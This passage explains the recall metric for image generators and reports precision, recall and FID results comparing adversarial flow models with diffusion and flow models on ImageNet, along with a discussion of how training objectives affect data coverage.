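### Recall of adversarial and flow models

Recall measures a much looser match. It counts a photograph of a heron as covered if a generated picture is close enough to it in a classifier's feature space, and a picture of a different heron can be close enough. A GAN can therefore have good recall without being able to reproduce any training photograph.

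Even a perfect generator would score a recall below 1, so a recall of 0.6 does not mean that the generator misses 40% of the data. Suppose the generator is perfect and the sphere around each generated image reaches its third-nearest generated neighbour. A new real image is then equally likely to take any rank among a generated image's neighbours, so on average it falls inside three spheres. But some real images fall inside many spheres and others inside none, especially in high-dimensional spaces, which lowers recall. Recall is therefore most useful for comparing models under the same conditions.

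In their work on adversarial flow models, Lin and colleagues report precision and recall for ImageNet at 256 × 256 pixels. Without guidance, the recall figures include 0.53 and 0.54 for adversarial flow models, and 0.63 to 0.67 for diffusion and flow models. The adversarial models were no worse in precision, at 0.72 to 0.81. Their largest one-step model had an FID of 3.98, much better than the 8.30 of SiT, a flow model that took 250 steps. In this comparison, the adversarial models made more realistic images but covered less of the data.

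With guidance, the figures are closer together. They include 0.56 and 0.59 for adversarial flow models and 0.59 to 0.65 for diffusion and flow models.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model differ because of their training objectives. Flow matching uses a squared error that favours covering all of the data, which leads the model to produce many samples unlike any real image, while the adversarial objective is less sensitive to outliers. This agrees with the analysis of the non-saturating loss, which penalises unrealistic samples much more than failing to cover some of the data.

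The comparison can't isolate the effect of the adversarial loss, because the models also differ in training time, number of steps and sometimes architecture. Experiments that add a discriminator to an already trained model come closer to isolating it, and they show no consistent loss of variety. Recall rose slightly for SiT, fell slightly for JiT, and rose for both pixel diffusion models that Lin, Zhang and colleagues trained further. Those models could already produce a wide range of images before adversarial training began, whereas a GAN trained from scratch has to learn to produce each kind of image through its discriminator.
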